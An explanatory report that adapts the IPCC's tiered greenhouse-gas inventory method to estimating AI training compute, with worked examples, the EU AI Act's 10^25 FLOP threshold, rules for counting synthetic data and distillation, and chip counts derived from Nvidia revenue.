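# Estimating AI training compute without meters, using the method of greenhouse gas inventories

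## How emissions and training compute are calculated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Regulators treat it as a rough sign of what a model can do, since models trained with more compute have generally performed better. The companies that train the largest models rarely publish the figure, and outsiders can't measure it directly, so they have to estimate it.

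Since the 1990s, governments have largely estimated carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from fuel by multiplying the amount of fuel their country burned by the CO2 that each unit gives off. No country measures the CO2 from every boiler, lorry and power station. National statisticians follow rules written by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. An estimate of training compute uses the same arithmetic, with the number of chips and the hours they ran in place of the amount of fuel.

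### The inventory equation

A national greenhouse gas inventory is an estimate of all the emissions of specified gases that human activity causes on a country's territory in a calendar year, and of removals, such as the CO2 that managed forests take up. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement obliges every party to submit an inventory regularly, according to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The rules for compiling it are in the *2006 IPCC Guidelines*, according to the research institute IIED (2023). They divide the economy into energy, industrial processes, land use (including farming) and waste, then into categories such as transport and subcategories such as cars. Compilers estimate each subcategory and add up the results for each gas.

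The simplest and most common method in the guidelines, which the IPCC (2008) sets out in a short primer, needs only two numbers:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are the amount of an activity, such as the fuel burned by a country's power stations. The emission factor is the emissions per unit of activity, such as the tonnes of CO2 from each gigajoule (GJ, a unit of energy) of fuel. Some sources need other equations. For example, landfill waste gives off gas for years after it is buried, so the guidelines model its decay over time. For forests, they offer methods that track changes in the stock of carbon.

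*Uncertainty analysis in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Ezcurra, 2025) is part of a training course run under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which countries submit their inventories. In its worked example, a consumer burned 18,710 GJ of gas oil, a fuel close to diesel, in a year. The emission factor is 0.0741 tonnes of CO2 per GJ.

18,710 GJ × 0.0741 t CO2 per GJ = 1,386 t CO2

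Fuel is not sold by the gigajoule, so the activity data already contain a conversion. Ezcurra also derives the same result from a volume of 500 cubic metres. At a density of 0.87 tonnes per cubic metre, that volume weighs 435 tonnes. Each tonne releases 43.0 GJ when it burns (the fuel's net calorific value), so the total is 18,705 GJ, or 18,710 after rounding.

The emission factor for CO2 is based on the fuel's carbon content. The International Energy Agency explains that burning a fuel doesn't destroy its carbon (IEA (2026)), so the mass of carbon burned determines the mass of CO2 released. A carbon atom has a relative mass of 12 and a CO2 molecule 44, so each kilogram of carbon becomes 44/12, or about 3.67, kilograms of CO2. Gas oil's factor of 74.1 kg of CO2 per GJ therefore corresponds to about 20.2 kg of carbon per GJ. The IPCC's published factors assume that all the carbon oxidises,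 according to UNFCCC (2023), a course for experts who review inventories. Methane and nitrous oxide emissions from burning the fuel are harder to estimate because they depend on the equipment and how its operators run it.

### One fuel through three tiers

The IPCC sorts its methods into three tiers by level of detail. Tier 1 uses default factors, which are averages that the IPCC publishes for use anywhere. Tier 2 uses country-specific factors. Tier 3, the most demanding, uses detailed models or data from individual facilities. For burning fuel in a fixed installation, the UNFCCC's course summarizes the tiers as default, country-specific, and plant- or technology-specific.

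Ezcurra's 1,386 tonnes is a Tier 1 estimate because 0.0741 is the IPCC's default emission factor for gas oil. The regulatory annex *Reference values for calculation factors* (2019) lists the same value, as 74.1 tonnes per terajoule, and cites the 2006 guidelines. A compiler in any country could use the factor knowing only that the fuel is gas oil.

Suppose now that the consumer is in the Netherlands. The Dutch government has published its own table of factors every year since 2004, and the current edition, Zijlema (2026), in *The Netherlands' list of fuels and standard CO2 emission factors*, gives 72.5 kg of CO2 per GJ for the fossil part of gas oil and diesel. With that factor the estimate rises to Tier 2:

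18,710 GJ × 0.0725 t CO2 per GJ = 1,356 t CO2

The result is 30 tonnes lower, a difference of about 2%. The Dutch list also has a national calorific value for this fuel, 43.2 GJ per tonne, so a compiler who started from the 500 cubic metres would get 18,792 GJ and 1,362 tonnes. Countries can replace defaults one at a time. For crude oil, for example, the Dutch list uses a national calorific value with the IPCC's emission factor.

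At Tier 3 the data come from the plant itself. Its operator might have a laboratory test fuel samples for carbon content and calorific value, and determine how much of the carbon actually burns. If the fuel contained 20.0 kg of carbon per GJ and 99.5% of it burned (invented figures), the plant's own emission factor would be 20.0 × 44/12 × 0.995, or about 73.0 kg of CO2 per GJ, and its emissions would be 1,365 tonnes. Alternatively, the operator can install instruments in the chimney to record the CO2 concentration and gas flow, and calculate emissions from the readings without an emission factor. This is the closest an inventory comes to using a meter, but the UNFCCC's reviewers still want fuel consumption data so they can reconcile the plant's data with the national energy statistics.

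The tiers produce similar estimates for gas oil because its carbon content varies little between supplies. For other sources, the estimates can differ much more. IIED observes that moving up a tier generally improves accuracy but adds cost and complexity.

Tier 1 exists so that a country with few statisticians and little money can still complete an inventory. *Approaches to Data Collection* (Eggleston, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the IPCC's update to the guidelines, states that a Tier 1 estimate is possible for every category because each half of the equation has a fallback. The guidelines supply the emission factor. The activity data normally come from national or international statistics, and often from a close proxy, as when compilers treat fuel sold as fuel burned. If no statistics exist, the compiler may use surrogate data, meaning a related quantity that is recorded.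 For instance, a country with no figures for the diesel burned in private generators could start from the number of generators it imported. As a last resort, the guidelines accept expert judgement.

Almost every category has a Tier 1 method. The UNFCCC's course names one exception in the energy sector, the injection and storage of captured CO2 underground. The 2006 guidelines offer neither a Tier 1 nor a Tier 2 method for this activity because each storage site is different. Where a Tier 1 method exists, it ensures that the compiler can report a figure, but that figure may be inaccurate.

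### Two formulas for training compute

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters' values. The computer feeds the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual text, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words).

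Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. By convention, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total counts as two FLOP, even though many chips do both in a single instruction. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training the original Transformer, the 2017 design from which current language models descend, took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took roughly five million times as many.

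There are two ways to calculate the total, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains both. A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × duration × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is its maker's figure for the most operations per second it can perform in the number format the training run uses. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, counting only the operations the model needs. It is always well below 100%, partly because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips.

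Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit format. If the run lasted 70 days, or 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation (both round figures, assumed here for the sake of the example), then:

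16,384 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 6.05 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

A parameter-based estimate ignores the machines and counts the operations that the mathematics of the model requires:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter per token. Two of these occur in the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. In a typical layer, every parameter is a weight. The computer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it needs about two million FLOP per token in the forward pass.

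The other four operations belong to the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters. It calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. It also calculates how much each input to a layer contributed, because those inputs came from the previous layer, which needs correcting too. Each of these calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so the forward and backward passes together take six. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing, since developers usually add up the corrections from a large batch of text and apply them all at once.

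The formula counts only *active* parameters because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The count of training tokens includes repeats, so training on the same text twice doubles it.

For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, all active, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from this formula, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a passage. This compute grows with the length of the passage. When Erben and colleagues included the missing part, the total rose to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula had missed only about 6% because most of the training used passages of around 8,000 tokens. A model trained mainly on passages of more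 than 100,000 tokens would need the fuller calculation.

The hardware example's nearly identical total is not evidence for either formula, because the 70 days and the 40% utilisation were assumptions. The example does show how the terms fit together. Multiplying the number of chips by the duration gives 27.5 million chip-hours, a quantity of activity like the gigajoules of gas oil. Multiplying the peak speed by the utilisation gives the operations per chip-hour, which corresponds to an emission factor and can be called a conversion factor. The parameter-based formula likewise multiplies an activity, the number of tokens, by a conversion factor, the operations per token.

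| Calculation | Quantity | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from gas oil (Tier 1) | 18,710 GJ | 0.0741 t CO2 per GJ | 1,386 t CO2 |
| Hardware-based estimate | 27.5 million chip-hours | 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Parameter-based estimate | 15.6 trillion tokens | 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP per token | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

In each row, an error in either number changes the result by the same proportion, so a chip count that is 10% too high makes the total 10% too high. The estimator can also look for the quantity and the rate in different places. A compiler in Kenya can take the amount of fuel from Kenyan statistics and the emission factor from an IPCC table. Someone estimating a training run can take the peak speed from Nvidia's data sheet while still searching for the number of chips.

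### Why outsiders estimate, and what depends on the answer

Developers have little need to estimate their own compute. Erben and colleagues argue that chips are so expensive that any major developer keeps careful accounts of how many it used and how efficiently. But they say developers rarely publish the total, and those that do often don't explain how they calculated it. At the time of the study, the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of specialised reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or of how it divided up its compute.

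Data centres keep logs of how busy their chips are. These logs are the closest thing to a meter for training compute, but no outside body reads them. Cloud companies, which rent chips to developers, hold data about their customers' workloads that could reveal the size of a training run. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether European law gives authorities the right to see this data, and thought that access might require new legislation or the companies' voluntary cooperation.

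Which formula an outsider can use depends on what information is available. The parameter-based formula has just two unknowns, but developers tend to guard both the design of a model and the size of its training data as trade secrets. The hardware-based formula has more terms, but outsiders can find information about several of them. Manufacturers report sales and publish peak speeds, and a building that houses 100,000 chips is hard to hide. Erben and colleagues think that coarse hardware-based estimates could be verified from public information if the companies that supply the computing power cooperated.

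Training compute is worth estimating because laws have begun to include compute thresholds, which are rules that apply to a model once its training compute passes a set amount. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Under Article 51(2), as adopted, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its provider must then notify the European Commission and meet additional obligations on safety and security.

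The threshold uses training compute as a stand-in for capability, which is much harder to measure before anyone has used the model. The operations themselves do no harm. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from its plans. Training compute also rises with cost, so the rule applies mainly to companies with a great deal of money. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so a model just under a fixed threshold can do more and more. The Act therefore lets the Commission update the threshold, and it provides a separate route for classifying a model that falls below it. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because they expected 10^25 to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

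The closer a model is to a regulatory threshold, the more accurate the estimate of its training compute has to be. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would drop below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the estimate were nearly four times too high. A model estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer exceed the threshold if the estimate were 20% too high.

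## Choosing what to count and which tier to use

An estimate of training compute can cover a single model, everything one developer trained in a year, or all the training in a country or the world. The European threshold applies to single models, while a government comparing its AI industry with a neighbour's would want a national total. Each quantity needs different data, and it is hard to convert one into another.

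### One model, one developer or one country

For one model, the estimator needs the inputs to either the parameter-based or the hardware-based formula. The model's history also matters, because its developer may have started from an older model or trained it on text that another model wrote.

A developer's total for a calendar year covers everything it trained, including experiments and models it never released. The estimator needs the number of chips the developer owned or rented, their average speed in operation, and the share of their time that went to training, but doesn't need to know the design of any particular model.

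To estimate a world total, you need the same averages and the number of chips in existence, which can be worked out mainly from sales. For a national total, you also need to know where the chips are. A developer's headquarters are a poor guide, since a company in California can train its models in Texas or Norway.

### How inventories set their boundary

Eggleston and colleagues tell compilers to check that their data cover the inventory's whole territory and the full calendar year. If a company reports by financial year, the compiler converts its figures to the calendar year, and if the statistics leave out a region, the compiler fills the gap. To prevent double counting, compilers assign each tonne of emissions to a single source category. A power station's CO2 belongs to electricity generation in the country where the station stands, even if customers abroad use the electricity. International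 shipping doesn't fit inside one territory, so countries report its emissions separately from their national totals. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a paper from Amazon by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, mentions this precedent when discussing where to attribute the emissions of AI training.

These rules suit chips well. A chip sits in one building, and each hour it runs falls in one year, so an estimator can assign every chip-hour to one country, one year and one developer. Rented chips need an extra rule, such as counting their hours under the customer and not the cloud company.

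A model's total, however, covers whatever went into the model rather than a territory and calendar year, so the totals of different models can overlap. Bashir and colleagues point out that if every company that deploys Meta's Llama 3 reported all the emissions from training it, the same emissions would be counted thousands of times. Training compute has the same problem. If ten developers each adapt the same base model, each new model's total includes the base model's operations, so adding the ten totals counts those operations ten times. The sum also leaves out experiments that led to no model.

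Estimating one model's compute from its developer's annual total is like estimating one ship's emissions from a country's fuel sales. Bashir and colleagues collected figures for three projects that reported the emissions of the final training run separately from those of the rest of the work. The final run produced 37% of the project's emissions for BLOOM and about 50% for OLMo, both open language models, but only 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. If compute was divided in the same proportions as emissions, crediting the whole project's compute to the final model would overstate that model's compute by a factor of between 2 and 25. None of these projects came from the largest commercial developers, whose ratios could be quite different.

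A smaller difficulty is that some training runs continue from one calendar year into the next, so neither year's total contains all of the run. Recent training runs have usually lasted two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. A three-month run that starts on a random date has a one-in-four chance of continuing into the next year.

An annual total does put an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. If a developer's chips could not have performed 10^25 operations in a year, no model it trained from scratch on those chips that year passed the European threshold. A total above 10^25 does not show that any model passed it, because the developer may have divided the operations among many models.

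### Which operations count towards a model

The AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" compute used for training, but "cumulative" can be interpreted in different ways. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that contributes directly to updating the final model's parameters. In unclear cases, they would count a computation if it updates those parameters itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

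Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while learning from the move took about 10^11 FLOP. The search counts under the proposed rule because its results depended on how well the program played at that point in training and would have been little use for training a different program. Leaving the search out would remove more than 99% of the total.

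Most synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model generates, is different because a developer can store it, sell it or use it to train several models. Erben and colleagues therefore treat it like text written by people, and exclude both the compute that generated it and the compute that trained the generating model. They also exclude this compute for practical reasons. An auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic, or which model produced them. Developers often generate many samples and keep only the best, so there is no standard amount of compute per sample.

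This recommendation conflicts with the AI Act's explanation of the threshold in Recital 111. (Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation.) The official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities that cumulative compute includes. Erben and colleagues say that the recital has to temper their recommendation, but they don't withdraw it.

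The European Commission (2025) took a middle position in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. A provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so a provider that generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. For models that don't pose systemic risk, the guidelines count only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, a narrower definition close to that of Erben and colleagues.

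The choice of rule can decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. Generating a token takes roughly one forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes 6. Suppose a developer generates text with a model the same size as the new one, keeps one token in ten, and trains once on each token it keeps. Each kept token then takes 20 operations per parameter to produce. If such tokens make up a fifth of the training data, generating them adds two-thirds to the total. A model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP under the rule of Erben and colleagues would be at 1.3 × 10^25 under the Commission's, which is over the threshold.

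The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| Activity | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Excluded | Included unless the data are public |
| Distillation (training a model to imitate a "teacher" model) | Teacher's training excluded; its computation while producing answers for the new model included | Teacher's training excluded; its computation included if it generates non-public data |
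| Merging trained models into one | Each model's own training included; a shared base counted once | Training of all the combined parameters included |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | Only the largest component's training included | Training of all the combined parameters included |
| Experiments and discarded versions | Excluded | Excluded if they contributed only lessons for the researchers |

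The treatment of distillation leaves a gap. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model that it never releases, then distil it into a smaller model whose own total is below 10^25 FLOP. Much of the smaller model's ability would come from operations that neither rule counts.

The rules differ most for a model assembled from existing ones. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would record 10^25 FLOP for the result, while the total under the European Commission's rule would apparently be 10^26. They use the lower figure because they doubt that combining models creates new abilities. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, though they had seen no evidence of any developer doing so.

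Whether to count experiments and failed runs is less contentious. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, also excludes discarded versions, on the ground that the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. These exclusions make the total easier to define but widen the gap between the compute counted for a model and the compute its developer used to create it.

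An outsider can seldom apply any of these rules exactly, because doing so means sorting operations by purpose. An estimate based on all of a developer's chip time includes experiments and data generation that ran on the same chips, but it leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer bought from another company. A parameter-based estimate counts only the training on the tokens, so it comes close to the rule of Erben and colleagues but may leave out compute that the Commission's rule counts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of models, sets a different boundary. It includes the compute of any base model but records fine-tuning separately. Two figures for the same model can therefore differ even if both are accurate, so an estimate should state which boundary it uses.

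### Tiered methods for AI's emissions

A search found several tiered methods for estimating AI's greenhouse gas emissions, but none for estimating training compute. The closest is in *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which cites the IPCC's guidelines as the established framework for carbon accounting. *Hugging Carbon* estimates the emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Unless a developer had published its emissions or energy use, the paper generally calculates the training compute, then converts it into electricity and then CO2.

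Wang and colleagues sorted the models into three tiers by how much each developer had disclosed. Their numbering is the reverse of the IPCC's, so Tier 1 contains the best-documented models, for which developers disclosed details such as the type of chip and the hours of use. For Tier 2 they knew the training compute but filled in typical values for the hardware. For Tier 3 they had at most the number of parameters, and estimated emissions from the pattern among better-documented models.

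To see how much accuracy the lower tiers lose, they hid known data and estimated the emissions again. In Tier 2, 90% of the new estimates were within a factor of about 1.2 of the originals, and in Tier 3 within a factor of about 2. The estimates were less accurate when compared with the emissions that developers had published for 292 models. Only 74% were within a factor of 2 of the published figure, and 82% within a factor of 3, even after the researchers had removed unreliable disclosures and the most extreme errors. Some of this error comes from the electricity supply and would not affect an estimate of compute. But all the models were open, and the method may do worse for closed models, whose developers publish less.

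Other schemes address the emissions that companies cause by using AI. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, numbers his tiers as the IPCC does. A customer that knows only what it spent uses Tier 1, one that knows or can estimate how many tokens it used uses Tier 2, and Tier 3 relies on the supplier's own emissions figures. He describes Tier 3 as currently empty because no major AI provider supplies independently checked figures for individual customers. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) likewise notes that its most detailed tiers need disclosures that mostly don't exist. Bashir and colleagues define their tiers by what prevents better reporting. Companies could report Tier 1 figures now, Tier 2 needs data that most of them don't collect, and Tier 3 needs agreement on rules, such as how to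 divide a base model's emissions among its users.

For compute itself, the nearest equivalent to the IPCC's tiers is Epoch AI's confidence grades. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", corresponding to 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 and about 31. The grade depends largely on how much the developer reported. Epoch AI grades its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "speculative", having inferred it from second-hand reports about the hardware and duration. The grades describe an estimate after someone has made it, whereas compilers also use the IPCC's tiers to choose a method and decide when to look for better data.

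### A three-tier ladder for training compute

The tiers below are this report's own adaptation of the IPCC's and have no official standing. They keep the IPCC's numbering, so Tier 1 needs the least information.

| Tier | Chips and hours | Operations per chip-hour | Training share | When to move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip sales, divided among countries or developers | Default factor for each type of chip | Default factor | The developer accounts for much of the total, or the range of the estimate includes a threshold |
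| 2 | Chips and opening dates of a particular developer or cluster | Known chip type and number format; utilisation from that developer's published runs | Estimate for that developer | The range still includes a threshold, and the developer or cloud provider will share records |
| 3 | Chip-hours from usage records, job by job | Utilisation and number format from the records | Purpose of each job from the records | Already the highest tier |

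Some default factors for Tier 1 already exist. Wang and colleagues list peak speeds and typical utilisation for 20 kinds of chip. For the H100, their peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and utilisation of 45% give a conversion factor of 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. The factor for the older A100 is 3.9 × 10^17, about a quarter as much.

An invented developer shows how an estimate might change. Sales data suggest that it has 100,000 H100s. At Tier 1 the estimator assumes that they ran all year and spent half their time on training, which makes 438 million chip-hours:

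438 million chip-hours × 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour = 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP

At Tier 2 the estimator learns that the cluster opened on 1 April, which leaves 330 million chip-hours of training, and that the developer's last published run achieved 38% utilisation. The estimate falls to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Tier 3 the developer's records show 290 million chip-hours of training at an average of 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, or 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Tier 3 is also the only tier that gives a figure for the model from the largest run, which took 60 million chip-hours, or about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

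An estimator can mix tiers. A country can combine Tier 3 data on its power stations with a Tier 1 estimate for a minor source, and a world total for training compute could likewise use Tier 2 for a few developers and Tier 1 for the rest.

There is no Tier 1 method for single models, though, because chip sales and average factors don't show how a developer divided its compute among models. They provide only the ceiling described earlier. Underground CO2 storage has no Tier 1 method either.

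The quality of a Tier 3 estimate depends on who kept the records. A developer knows the purpose of each job, while a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how they were connected. Erben and colleagues think that tens of thousands of chips on a fast network would be evidence of a large training run. But they say that multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and likely utilisation gives only an upper bound on the size of the run, and that records of data traffic between the chips also give only an upper bound. A more precise figure would require combining several kinds of measurement.

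### Key categories

Better data cost money, so compilers concentrate on the sources that matter most, which the IPCC calls key categories. In the simplest test in its guidelines, the compiler ranks all categories by size and counts down from the largest until the running total reaches 95% of total emissions. Every category counted is a key category and should have a Tier 2 or Tier 3 estimate, unless the country lacks the resources. The rest can stay at Tier 1. A country compiling its first inventory doesn't yet know the ranking, so Eggleston and colleagues suggest starting with rough estimates from readily available data, or with expert judgement about which sources are likely to be large.

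For training compute, the natural categories are developers, with one category for each of the largest and one for all the others. Erben and colleagues observe that relatively few organisations have clusters large enough to train a model above the European threshold. Open models show a similar concentration. Wang and colleagues estimated that training all 5,227 models emitted about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B alone, equal to about 14% of that total.

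Suppose five developers used 80% of the world's training compute in a year. If an estimator's figure for everyone else were 50% too high, the world total would be 10% too high. The same error in the figure for the five would make the total 40% too high. Time spent on the five therefore improves the total much more, and the estimator could leave hundreds of small developers at Tier 1.

The largest developers are also among the most secretive. Wang and colleagues excluded closed models, although they thought these had probably caused more emissions than the open ones. National statisticians rarely face this problem with large power stations, because the operators usually have to report their fuel use.

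A regulator enforcing a threshold would also prioritize differently from someone estimating a world total. If a company's largest model used somewhere between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it adds very little to the world's training compute, and someone applying the 95% test would leave it at Tier 1. But the European threshold lies inside that range, so the regulator needs a Tier 2 or Tier 3 estimate for this company more than for a developer whose latest model is certainly above 10^26 FLOP.

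## Estimating the number of chips from sales

To estimate the training compute of a developer, a country or the world, you first need a chip count. No statistical office counts AI chips, and most of the companies that design them don't publish how many they sell. Compilers of greenhouse gas inventories often face similar gaps. The IPCC chapter by Eggleston and colleagues ranks the ways to fill them: existing statistics first, then new data from surveys or measurements, then surrogate data, and expert judgement last.

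Chip counts come mostly from surrogate data, in this case the revenue that publicly listed companies must report every quarter. Dividing the revenue from a chip by its average price gives the number sold. A country without fuel statistics could similarly work out its petrol sales by dividing fuel tax receipts by the tax per litre. However, the tax per litre is public, while chip makers negotiate prices privately with each large customer.

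The main chip count of this kind comes from Epoch AI. Its most important estimate is for Nvidia, whose chips it estimates provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. The method needs no information about who bought the chips or where they are. It counts even smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded revenue when it first sold them.

### Dividing revenue by price

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a three-step calculation for each quarter. The first step is to find how much Nvidia earned from AI hardware. Nvidia splits its data centre revenue into "compute" (mainly chips and servers) and "networking" (the cables and switches that connect them). Compute revenue grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the one ending in January 2025. A little compute revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of it as hardware.

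The second step is to split the revenue by chip. The A100 was Nvidia's leading chip until late 2022, followed by the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and then the Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300). Nvidia doesn't regularly publish the split, but its executives discuss it with investors. For instance, they said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. Epoch AI has to estimate the remaining shares. It sets sales of one minor chip, the L40, to zero for lack of information.

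The third step is to divide each chip's revenue by its average price, for which Epoch AI uses these ranges:

| Chip | Period | Assumed average price |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 (a slower version for China) | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| B200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
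| B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The ranges are wide because the evidence conflicts. For a rack of 72 B200s, the bank HSBC estimated a price of about $36,000 per chip, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated $44,000 to $49,000. The disagreement is partly about what the price includes. A server with eight H100s costs roughly 38% more than the eight chips alone, and Nvidia's compute revenue includes that extra money only if Nvidia, rather than a company like Dell, builds the server. The right divisor is Nvidia's average compute revenue per chip, which is between the price of a bare chip and the price per chip of a complete server. Epoch AI thinks it is nearer the bare-chip price, since one 2023 article estimated that servers built by Nvidia brought in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue.

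A rough calculation for Hopper chips in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 assumes that 97% of compute revenue came from hardware and that Hopper made up 80% of that hardware revenue. It uses a price of $28,200 per chip, the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2024.

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 = $79.4 billion

$79.4 billion ÷ $28,200 per chip = 2.8 million chips

The estimate would range from 2.5 million to 3.2 million across the price range. Epoch AI's full model, which uses a separate share for each quarter, gives about 2.7 million for the calendar year 2024. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after the calendar quarters, so Epoch AI has to reassign some sales, as an inventory compiler does with a company that reports by financial year. Epoch AI assumes that chips sold at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter, which slightly misdates them when sales are rising.

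An error in how revenue is split between chip generations affects the estimate of total computing power more than the estimate of the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips as H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit format by that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5. At the middle of the 2025 price range, $1 billion of revenue corresponds to about 39,000 Hopper chips, or the same number of H100-equivalents. If the same revenue came from B200s at $37,000 each, it would correspond to 27,000 chips and 68,000 H100-equivalents.

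### The test against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped up to October of that year, leaving out China. His figure for Hopper was 4 million. For Blackwell he gave 6 million, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately, so in the usual sense the number was 3 million. Epoch AI compared both figures with its model:

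| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both, in H100-equivalents | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | 7% too low |

Rounding could explain the difference for Hopper, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million. It doesn't explain the difference for Blackwell, because 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million pieces of silicon, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million.

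Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited Hopper with some revenue that belonged to Blackwell, but this can explain only part of the shortfall in its Blackwell estimate. The surplus of 300,000 Hopper chips would have brought in about $7.7 billion at 2025 prices, enough to buy about 200,000 Blackwell chips, which is less than half of the number missing. The rest of the shortfall could come from assuming Blackwell prices that are too high, perhaps because cheaper versions sold better than Epoch AI thought.

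These are small errors for a count based on press reports of prices, but the Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found a bug in its Nvidia code in January 2026. The code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the chip count too low. Fixing the bug raised the Hopper estimate above the number that Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the Hopper total ended up almost where it had been.

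Epoch AI used the disclosure to choose the prices, so the disclosure can no longer serve as an independent test of the Hopper count. If the method had been wrong by 30%, a large enough change in prices would have produced the same agreement. Adjusting a model to fit a reliable figure is still reasonable, and it probably improved the estimate.

The adjustment may also have corrected the wrong number. Huang said the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips. Its model comes close to 4 million because it uses an average price nearer to $30,000. If Huang's price is right, the revenue estimate is too high, possibly because it includes servers or L40s. A higher price offsets this error in Hopper's total, but it would not help with the next generation, whose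 revenue may include a different amount of other equipment.

The Blackwell comparison is the better test of the method's accuracy, since Epoch AI doesn't mention adjusting the Blackwell prices to match Nvidia's figure. But it is a single test, and a new disclosure or a count of the chips' components would provide a useful second one.

### Other chip designers

Cambricon, a Chinese company, is one of the smallest designers but has the best statistics, because it publishes the number of units it sells. It sold 117,436 in 2025, including some small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimated from the revenue for these small chips that they made up about 7,000 of the total, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. The correction is so small that even a large error in it would barely change the number of AI chips.

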